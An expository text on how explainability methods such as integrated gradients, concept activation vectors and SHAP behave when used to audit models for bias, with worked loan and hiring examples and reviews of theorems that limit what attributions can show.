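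Other methods divide joint effects differently. Suppose a score is the lower of two ratings, 1 for income and 3 for neighbourhood, and both are 0 in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that, for this function, integrated gradients credits the lower rating with the entire score, while the game-theoretic rule behind KernelSHAP gives each rating half. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that any one attribution method is best. The uniqueness results take the baseline as given, so they don't help in choosing it.

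### Three baselines for the loan applicant

The baseline can change the apparent importance of the district completely:

| Baseline (income, district) | The applicant is compared with | Income | District | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | someone with no income outside the district | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | someone with the same income outside the district | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1) | someone with no income in the district | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

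All three rows are correct. With the baseline (0, 1), the district gets zero attribution because the applicant and the reference person both live there, which makes the factor (xⱼ − bⱼ) zero. Likewise, if the baseline shares the applicant's race or gender, that attribute gets zero attribution, however heavily the model penalises it. The baseline determines which two people are compared, so an auditor has to choose it before interpreting the attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers.

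The usual advice, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is to choose a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal, but this does not determine which baseline to use. Both (0, 0) and (0, 1) score exactly zero, yet only (0, 0) shows a penalty for the district. The baseline that isolates the full penalty, (0.8, 0), scores 0.8 and so does not meet the recommendation.

When only one feature differs, however, completeness makes its attribution equal to the difference between the two scores, so the auditor could get −0.4 by querying the model twice and subtracting. Integrated gradients adds information only when several features differ, and the attributions then depend on how the method splits the features' joint effects.

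### Baselines for images and tables

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that black pixels then get zero attribution, even if they make up the object that the model recognised. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

The baseline determines whether dark skin appears to help or harm a portrait's score in the earlier model, which scores portraits by the average brightness of the face, from 0 for black to 1 for white. If a face has a brightness of 0.2, its pixels get a total attribution of +0.2 from a black baseline, which looks like a small benefit, but −0.8 from a white baseline, which looks like a large penalty. Integrated gradients does reveal the model's dependence on brightness, which LIME's default settings hide.

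Sturmfels and colleagues describe several alternative baselines, each with a drawback. Using the valid image furthest from the original avoids ignoring pixels of one colour, but that image still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives more weight to fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. With random noise, some baseline pixels happen to match the original and get almost no attribution.

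The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 images, measuring how well an explanation ranks the pixels that affect the model's score. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black image, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy, where higher is better. Such rankings need caution because they can depend on how the test removes pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

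In tables, zero is often a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, yet an all-zero baseline gives that reading no attribution. Haug, Zürn and colleagues add in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) that zero does not mean "missing" when it is the code for a category. If a table codes white applicants as 0 and Black applicants as 1, an all-zero baseline gives race zero attribution for every white applicant. Reversing the codes would do the same for every Black applicant, so whoever prepared the data may have unknowingly determined which group serves as the baseline.

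Haug and colleagues tested six types of baseline on five tabular datasets, including COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records. They replaced the features that each explanation ranked highest with noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. Averages of training examples, constants, blurred records and slightly noisy copies of the input generally worked well. Random values from each column's full range and the most distant record generally worked badly, possibly because they resemble no real data. No baseline was best everywhere. The test measures how well a baseline helps find influential columns, not whether the attribution for a protected attribute has the right size.

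Categorical features cause another problem, because the path passes through values that no person has, such as living halfway in the marked district. Suppose the lender replaces p in its formula with the ninth root of p. Zero and one are their own ninth roots, so every real applicant keeps the same score. But with the baseline (0, 0), the district's attribution changes from −0.2 to −0.04. With p⁹ instead, it becomes −0.36. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the formulas differ at values like p = 0.5. With the baseline (0.8, 0), all three versions give −0.4, which is a good reason to include a baseline that differs from the applicant only in the protected attribute.

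### Averaging over several baselines

An auditor can avoid relying on one reference person by averaging the results over many. One version of this, expected gradients, uses randomly chosen training examples as baselines. The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. Sturmfels and colleagues note that expected gradients needs more samples than ordinary integrated gradients to reach a stable answer.

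Because the attributions are averaged over a reference group, they depend on who is in it. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of them live in the marked district regardless of income. Averaged over everyone, our applicant's income gets about +0.19 and the district about −0.16. The total is only 0.025, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.4 and the average of 0.375. The half of the reference group who live in the district contribute nothing to the district's attribution.

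The district's attribution would be about −0.03 if 90% of the reference group lived there and about −0.29 if 10% did, even with the same formula and applicant. A penalty on the largest group can therefore look small because most of the reference people also belong to that group.

One solution is to draw all the baselines from the other group, which gives the district an attribution of about −0.33 in this example. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) similarly explains a tissue slide that contains a tumour by comparing it with slides that do not. It reports that an average over the whole dataset often favours the dominant class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices, and that researchers should report those choices alongside the results.

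### Baselines for text

Text needs an extra step because gradients can't be computed for words directly. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long. Integrated gradients works on these numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues set them all to zero in the baseline. They acknowledge that this baseline matches no real text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

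For the baseline, later work often uses tokens the model already knows. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the average embedding, the padding token that fills unused space, and the mask token that stands for a hidden word during training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the last two by the model's output, which should be near zero. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, the output was 0.05 to 0.08 with mask tokens and 0.69 to 1.12 with padding. For a single token, both gave about 1.4.

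The mask token is a suitable baseline for models trained to fill in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model of this type and notes that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no equivalent. Autoregressive models were not trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so auditors have no obvious neutral baseline for them.

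A neutral baseline may be the wrong choice for detecting bias. To find out whether a toxicity model treats "Black" differently from "white", an auditor can take a comment containing "Black" and use the same comment with "white" instead as the baseline. If each word is a single token, integrated gradients attributes the entire difference between the two scores to "Black". With two groups, the size of this difference is the individual unfairness of the comment. Querying the model once with each version of the comment would give the same number.

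### From embeddings to one number per word

Integrated gradients gives an attribution to every number in a word's embedding, and an auditor has to combine them into one. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compare the two usual ways. If u₁ to u_d are the attributions for a word's d numbers, then

mean = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d) / d

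L2 norm = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

The mean keeps the sign, so it can show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Multiplying it by d and summing over all the words gives the total that completeness requires. The L2 norm is never negative, so it shows only the strength of the attributions, and its values do not generally add up to the difference in scores.

The mean and the L2 norm can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose a model represents each word with four numbers, and the attributions are +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 for "Black" and +0.1 each for "angry". "Angry" looks more important by the mean (0.1 versus 0), but "Black" looks more important by the L2 norm (about 0.45 versus 0.2). The mean of zero is correct in the sense that the effects cancel along this path. The L2 norm shows that the model responded to the word, but it could also flag a word whose effects always cancel and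 never change a decision.

Zaman and Belinkov tested both the mean and the L2 norm on models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They explained the same examples in English and four other languages, then measured how well the attributions of matching words agreed. For integrated gradients, the average rank correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. They interpret agreement across translations as a sign of faithfulness, but scores would also agree across languages if a method always gave high scores to long or rare words.

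Wang and colleagues, who compared the two reductions as bias detectors, note that the mean depends on getting the direction of each word's contribution right. An auditor needs that direction to tell whether naming a group made a comment look more or less toxic, and the L2 norm does not provide it.

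## How concept activation vectors work

Gender, like skin tone or dialect, is rarely contained in a single part of an input. The same pixel may show hair in one portrait and a wall in the next, so no pixel represents gender. Similarly, a language model may split an unusual first name into fragments that individually reveal nothing about the person. An auditor using LIME or integrated gradients therefore has to judge whether highlighted hair, lips and collar together represent "woman".

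*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that, unlike feature attribution, starts with a concept. The auditor chooses the concept and defines it with examples, then measures how the model's score responds to it. The concept need not be an input feature or a label in the training data.

### From examples to a direction

The auditor collects inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of women, and counterexamples, usually random photographs. Thirty images per concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests. For gender, they point to existing collections of labelled faces. The auditor runs both sets through the trained model and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has m units, each photograph becomes a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space.

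Next, the auditor trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept examples.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and their average activations are (3, 4) for the photographs of women and (0, 0) for the random photographs. If both sets are spread equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two averages. The CAV then points along (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

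The same steps work for tables and text. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) uses the sex column of a census dataset to define the concepts "female" and "male" for a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

### From a direction to a score

The rest of the network turns the activations a(x) of an input x into a score h for the class. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

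S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where v is the CAV and ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. S(x) is positive if a tiny shift towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

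A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for almost every input, and a score near 0.5 means the concept does not consistently raise or lower it.

Suppose the network computes the score for the class "executive" as 0.6a₁ − 0.3a₂. The gradient is (0.6, −0.3) for every photograph, so a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) for "woman" gives a sensitivity of 0.36 − 0.24 = +0.12. Moving the activations toward "woman" therefore raises the executive score for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. Now the auditor replaces a few of the example photographs, which rotates the CAV by about 13 degrees to (0.4, 0.917). The sensitivity becomes 0.24 − 0.275, or about −0.035, and the TCAV score falls to 0 even though the model has not changed.

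The jump is so large because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. Both sensitivities are small. A CAV pointing in the same direction as the gradient would have a sensitivity of 0.67, but its TCAV score would also be 1. A high TCAV score therefore shows that an effect is widespread but doesn't measure how strong it is. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivity.

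Inputs with zero sensitivity also distort the TCAV score, because they are grouped with the negative ones. If a concept raises the class score for 40% of a class and has no effect on the rest, the TCAV score is 0.4. The concept's influence then looks slightly negative, although it doesn't lower the class score for any input. Sensitivity can be zero where the class score has levelled off, which is the same weakness of gradients that led to integrated gradients.

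The score in the example could only be 0 or 1, because a weighted sum has the same gradient for every input. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds at any layer followed only by linear steps, as the layers near the end of image classifiers usually are. A score between 0 and 1 requires a gradient that varies between inputs. If later layers changed the weight of a₂ to −0.6 for 30% of the photographs, the first CAV would have a sensitivity of −0.12 for those photographs and a TCAV score of 0.7.

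Researchers disagree about how to handle such layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out. Aslam and colleagues recommend the last one as a fast substitute for the few layers before it, because the scores mostly agreed to at least 0.75, where 1 means identical. But an agreement of 0.75 means the scores differ by 0.25 on average, enough to turn a 0.6 into a 0.35. Averaging over many CAVs gives intermediate scores at the last layer, but these measure how often the CAV comes out positive, not what share of the inputs the concept affects.

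### Repeating the test with new counterexamples

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image classifier, this removed a spurious finding that dots were important for recognising zebras. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on two random sets, usually with 30 runs.

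A small effect can pass the test. For example, if the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is clearly significant. The test reuses the same concept examples in every run, so it guards against unlucky counterexamples but not against a skewed choice of concept examples.

More counterexamples make the CAV more stable, but not necessarily the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. They ran experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, and in most of them the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of that sensitivity. They advise averaging the scores of many runs with a modest N.

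Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that splitting the examples among many runs makes each CAV noisier. They train one CAV on all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. In the version they consider most principled, each input contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity due to the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.1 in the two-number example, the sensitivities of +0.12 and −0.035 contribute 0.88 and 0.36 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers convey the uncertainty much better. They still do not measure the size of the effect, because τ shrinks as examples accumulate, and even a tiny effect then contributes almost 0 or 1.

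The choice of classifier also matters. Aslam and colleagues got steadier scores by replacing the usual support vector machine with SignalCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for stable CAVs, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) prefers "pattern" CAVs because they resist noise. For a concept that is either present or absent, these three alternatives give the same direction, from the average of the counterexamples to the average of the examples.

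### Comparing women directly with men

Random photographs are poor counterexamples for gender because many show no people, so the classifier may learn to separate people from objects. Suppose photographs of men have average activations of (4, 3) in the two-unit layer. The CAV for "man" against random photographs is (0.8, 0.6), and the sensitivity is +0.30. "Woman" and "man" then both have a TCAV score of 1, perhaps only because executives are people.

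Kim and colleagues solve this with a relative CAV, for which the auditor trains the classifier to separate women from men. The arrow from the men's average to the women's is (−1, 1), or about (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The sensitivity along it is −0.42 − 0.21, or about −0.64, so the TCAV score is 0. Relative to men, "woman" lowers the executive score for every photograph. An auditor who used only the first CAV, with its random counterexamples, would have concluded the opposite.

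With more than two groups, the relative CAV for each group can use the examples from all the other groups as counterexamples. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including tests of gender and race in two image classifiers.

A relative CAV still does not measure individual unfairness, because the sensitivity only describes how the score changes for a very small move from one group towards the other, and the score may move the opposite way further along.

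### Encoded in the network or used in the decision

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept and whether its prediction uses that concept. A network encodes a concept if a classifier can read it from the activations, and the accuracy of the CAV's classifier on new examples measures this. The sensitivity is meant to show whether the prediction uses the concept.

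A network can encode a concept perfectly even when the concept doesn't affect its output. In the two-unit layer, a CAV of (0.447, 0.894) has a sensitivity of zero because its effects through a₁ and a₂ cancel. Even if the classifier separated women from men without error, a shift in that direction would leave the executive score unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could detect simple concepts such as colours in every layer of a network, while accuracy for people and objects rose in later layers. Finding gender in a hiring model's activations therefore does not show that gender influenced its decisions.

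If the classifier has low accuracy on new examples, the CAV probably does not represent the concept, and the TCAV score has no clear meaning. Nicolson and colleagues generally used only CAVs with an accuracy of at least 90%.

Even an accurate CAV with a clear sensitivity may not show that the model relies on the concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that testing concepts one at a time credits each with the effects of others that appear alongside it in the auditor's data. They trained a network to classify skin lesions, with the dark rim of a microscope lens added to 40% of the melanoma images. They then tested the network for a timestamp that was in no training image but often appeared with the rim in the test images. The importance scores of nine artifacts and nine diagnoses added up to 100%, so an equal share would be 5.6%. The timestamp scored about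 9% with difference-of-means CAVs, while with ordinary CAVs it scored between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test images.

Rane and colleagues treat the timestamp's true importance as zero because the network could not have learned to rely on it. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since networks can also react to unfamiliar patterns. The instability of the ordinary CAVs is a problem whether or not the assumption holds.

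Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. The timestamp explained less than 1%. When applied to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, ICON pointed to sex as a shortcut. The researchers checked this by retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining gives much stronger evidence than any score that a network uses a concept, but an outside auditor can rarely do it.

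ICON also has a drawback for bias audits, because it assigns the variation that two concepts share to the stronger one. If a lender's model relied on income and income correlated with race, ICON could attribute almost nothing to race even though the model's decisions differed by race.

### A "woman" set that also measures race

Nicolson and colleagues tested three properties of CAVs that can mislead an auditor. One is entanglement, where a CAV represents concepts besides the one in its label. They built a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and trained networks on several versions of it. In one version, only triangles could be red, although triangles could also have other colours. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, yet "red" had a high TCAV score for it. In the original version, where every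 combination was equally likely, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers.

The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red. The perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but redness could still have raised the class score.

The same thing can happen with a set of photographs labelled "woman" if most of the women are white. Suppose one activation is 1 for women and 0 for men, another is 1 for white people and 0 for everyone else, and the class score is

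−0.3 × woman + 0.5 × white

This model penalises every woman by 0.3 and favours every white person by 0.5. The auditor's examples are women, 90% of them white, with average activations of (1, 0.9). Half of the counterexamples are women and half are white, so their average is (0.5, 0.5). The arrow from the second average to the first is (0.5, 0.4), and its sensitivity before scaling is −0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05. The TCAV score is therefore 1, and the model appears to favour women. With a racially balanced set of women, the arrow is (0.5, 0), the sensitivity is −0.15 and the score is 0. In this example, the sign is wrong whenever more than 80% of the women are white.

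The significance test would not detect the error, because all 500 runs would use the same photographs of women. A relative CAV would correct it if the photographs of men were also 90% white, since race would then cancel out. But the result would mostly reflect how the model treats white women and white men. To learn how the model treats Black women, the auditor needs photographs of Black women and Black men.

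Auditors can look for entanglement in several ways:

- Nicolson and colleagues recommend measuring the angles between CAVs. If the CAVs for "woman" and "white" point in similar directions, their scores cannot be separated.
- Kim and colleagues sort other images by their similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. If white women come first for "woman", the set is probably skewed.
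- The reproducibility study advises taking all the examples and counterexamples from one class, so that the CAV does not also pick up whatever distinguishes the classes.

Balanced examples remove only the entanglement that comes from the auditor's photographs. If the training data nearly always combined two traits, the network may have learned a single direction for both, in which case no choice of photographs can separate them. In another version of Elements, where red objects were always triangles and triangles always red, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

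Counterexamples can entangle concepts too. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. CAVs trained with random counterexamples had accuracies of only 50% to 65%, so they switched to images labelled as lacking the feature, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for opposite concepts were then often more similar to each other than to any others, probably because they shared counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could support meaningful scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers and matched medical expectations, with irregular features counting towards melanoma. Plausible results therefore don't prove that a CAV represents its concept.

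### Different answers at different layers

An auditor has to choose the layer at which to compute the CAV, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs v₁ and v₂ from two layers consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the network:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

where f converts the activations a of the earlier layer into those of the later one. They proved that this is possible only if f is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along v₁. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. When they searched directly for the best match to a "striped" CAV in the next layer of an image classifier, some error always remained.

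TCAV scores can therefore conflict between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both. To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues computed a statistic that is 1 when a concept's influence has the same direction at all layers and 0 when the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a large image classifier. However, it was 0.5 or lower in 23% of the results for Elements and 14% for the image classifier, meaning that the influence at a quarter or more of the layers had the opposite direction to the rest.

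Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. An auditor should also report the results for every layer tested, because choosing a layer after seeing the results can sometimes determine the conclusion. Differences between layers can also be informative. In the skin-lesion experiment, ICON detected the microscope rim in the early layers even of a network trained on images without it, but not in the final layers. In the network trained on images with the rim, it remained detectable through to the prediction. A concept that is present only in early layers has probably not affected the decision.

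### Dependence on position

A CAV can also represent a concept at a particular location in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images from the Elements dataset with striped objects only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the "striped on the left" CAV had a high TCAV score, while the score for "striped on the right" often did not differ significantly from chance. These scores are correct for a class defined by position, but an auditor who did not know where the striped objects were in the training examples for each CAV would misread them.

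To address this, they propose displaying the CAV as a map. In many image networks, the activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture, so the auditor can arrange the CAV in the same grid and compute its length at each position. In the melanoma classifier, the map for "dark borders" was strongest along the top edge, which suggested that the CAV represented borders there better than elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate but hardly changed the map.

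The same error can occur with portraits. If the photographs of women are close-ups and those of men show the upper body, a relative CAV will partly measure how much of the frame the face fills. The auditor can remove that difference by cropping both sets the same way before training the classifier.

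## What mathematics says about reading bias from attributions

An auditor who sees a ZIP code with an attribution of −0.2 usually wants to know whether this applicant's score would change with a different ZIP code, or whether the lender's models rely on ZIP code more than on income. The attribution does not directly measure either, and two recent theorems limit what the auditor can infer from it. One concerns how a single model's score responds to a feature, and the other how the ranking of features changes when the lender retrains the model.

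### Reading an attribution as a statistical test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. The auditor picks an applicant, a feature and a range around the applicant's value for that feature, then asks whether the score changes when only that feature moves within the range. The null hypothesis is that the score does not change, and the alternative is that it changes by at least some chosen amount. The auditor sees only the attributions and applies a rule to them, such as "report a dependence if the attribution exceeds 0.1 in size".

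Two probabilities measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly reports no dependence, for whichever independent model it handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that it correctly reports a dependence, for whichever dependent model it handles worst.

An auditor who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always reports a dependence gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both add up to 1, and the theorem says that no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better:

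specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This holds for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, two of the axioms behind integrated gradients, if the class of possible models is rich enough. It also holds if the auditor asks whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose the invented lender replaces the yes-or-no district with a neighbourhood rating between 0 and 1, and the score is an income term plus a rating term. An applicant has a rating of 0.8, the baseline rating is 0, and the auditor asks what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. For a score of this form, any complete and linear method gives the rating an attribution equal to its term at 0.8 minus its term at 0. Here are four possible rating terms, with straight lines between the values shown:

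| Model | Term at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | lowers the score |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | none |
| D | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | raises the score |

Models A and B have the same attributions, so any rule based on them must treat the two models alike. If the rule reports "no dependence" 70% of the time when the attribution is 0, it is right about A 70% of the time and about B 30%. Whatever percentage the auditor chooses, the two accuracy rates add up to 100%. A non-zero attribution is no more informative, because C and D also share one. In model D the rating has a negative attribution, yet a higher rating would help this applicant.

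The general proof uses the same method. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can behave in any given way near the applicant and still have any given number as its attribution. Completeness ties the attribution to the score at the baseline, so one can change the model outside the auditor's range to get the desired attribution. Linearity allows the construction to handle one feature at a time. The model needs only a few straight pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. A linear model can't be changed outside the auditor's range without also changing inside it, so its attributions do reveal how it behaves.

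Attributions still contain information under the theorem. In all four models, the attribution is exactly the difference between the model's output at a rating of 0.8 and its output at a rating of 0. It is a mistake to infer the effect of some other change from this comparison with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers made this mistake by concluding from attributions close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

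### Which methods and features the theorem covers

The theorem applies to integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. It does not apply to LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the difference in scores, or to concept activation vectors, which give no attributions to input features. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an auditor can get the correct answer from the gradient if the range is small enough. Over wider ranges the gradient can fail too, so a method is not necessarily reliable just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

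The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no feature such as whether someone lives in a particular district. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values. For a feature with only two values, the attribution equals the effect of switching the feature's value if the score is a sum of separate terms and the baseline has the other value. The attribution can still mislead when features interact, as in the earlier example where group membership had an attribution of zero but added 0.5 to a person's score.

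Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as badly as the theorem allows. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 test examples, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it varied unusually strongly. Rules for predicting these results from SHAP or integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method improved much on guessing.

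The good results for LIME may not apply to the standard software. Bilodeau and colleagues fitted the surrogate model to small random variations of the input, whereas the software sorts tabular values into bins. The image results matter less for bias because they concern individual pixels, and an auditor is more likely to ask about a face or a hairstyle.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors first define the exact question, then query the model repeatedly to answer it. For the original loan applicant, two queries, one with the district and one without, give the penalty of 0.4 points, and this result doesn't depend on a kernel width or baseline. An auditor can repeat the two queries for every applicant. If incomes in the district are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is 0.25 and the largest is 0.5.

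A feature with many values needs more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose score cannot change faster than a known rate. They prove that enough random queries within the input range will detect a dependence with a probability as close to 100% as the auditor likes, without false alarms. If the rate limit is 1 and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in the output when a single feature changes by up to 5%, about a dozen queries give a probability above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features they estimate roughly 20,000 queries, and the number is much higher if the output changes only in a far corner of the range.

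Direct querying requires the auditor to know which features to switch. Suppose the lender also records a phone area code, and the model applies the penalty if either the address or the area code points to the marked district. If both do, switching only one leaves the score unchanged. The auditor has to switch both, and a real application form has far too many combinations to try. LIME or integrated gradients can suggest which features to test, and direct queries can then check the suggestion.

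### When retraining reverses the ranking

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what happens when a lender retrains the same kind of model with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They wrongly say the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves that completeness and linearity are incompatible. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both, but the paper's own result doesn't depend on this mistake.

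If two columns, a and b, are equal for every applicant, one training run might produce the score 0.9a + 0.1b and another 0.1a + 0.9b. The two models score each applicant identically, but a is the more important feature in the first and b in the second. If an auditor regards a as a proxy for race and b as a legitimate feature, the first model looks much worse than the second.

The theorem says that when such pairs of models exist, no ranking of the features can have all three of these properties:

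- It matches the importance of the features in every model.
- It stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof takes four lines. A fixed ranking must put either a or b first, so it contradicts one of the two models. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

Caraker and colleagues show that training produces such pairs if the two features are correlated and play interchangeable roles in the data, the training involves some randomness, and the procedure has no built-in preference for either feature. Each ranking of the two features then occurs with probability one half. An audit that flags a model whenever the proxy ranks above the legitimate feature would therefore flag half of the retrained models, and audits of two separately retrained models would disagree half the time.

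Correlation alone is not enough, because the two features must also be about equally important. Let Δ be the average gap between their importances and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. The probability that a retrained model reverses the usual order is approximately

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% if the gap is zero, 31% if it is half of σ, and about 2% if it is twice σ. The theorem about fairness audits, as printed, allows a gap of up to nearly 2σ at the usual 5% significance level. By the formula, the audit's verdict would then be quite predictable, so the comparison with a coin flip applies only when the two features are almost equally important.

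The same pattern appears in real data. In a dataset of breast tumours, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its ranking reversed in only 2%. Caraker and colleagues also tested 32,581 loans from Lending Club. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no correlated pair had an unstable ranking.

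Whether this instability matters depends on the audit rule. An auditor who asks only whether the proxy has any influence would get the same answer from both models in the example, because the weight of a is nonzero in each (0.9 and 0.1). The instability affects conclusions about which feature matters more.

### How often rankings are unstable

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, and measured feature importance with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models gave the less common order of importance. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets, or 68%, were unstable.

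The 68% figure includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if neither feature has anything to do with a protected group, so it doesn't mean that audits would be unreliable for 68% of datasets. Datasets with more features also have more chances to include such a pair. The share was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But it can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. They calculate that a pair that reverses only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent.

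Instability also affects explanations for individual applicants. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, so retraining a model could change the reasons they give.

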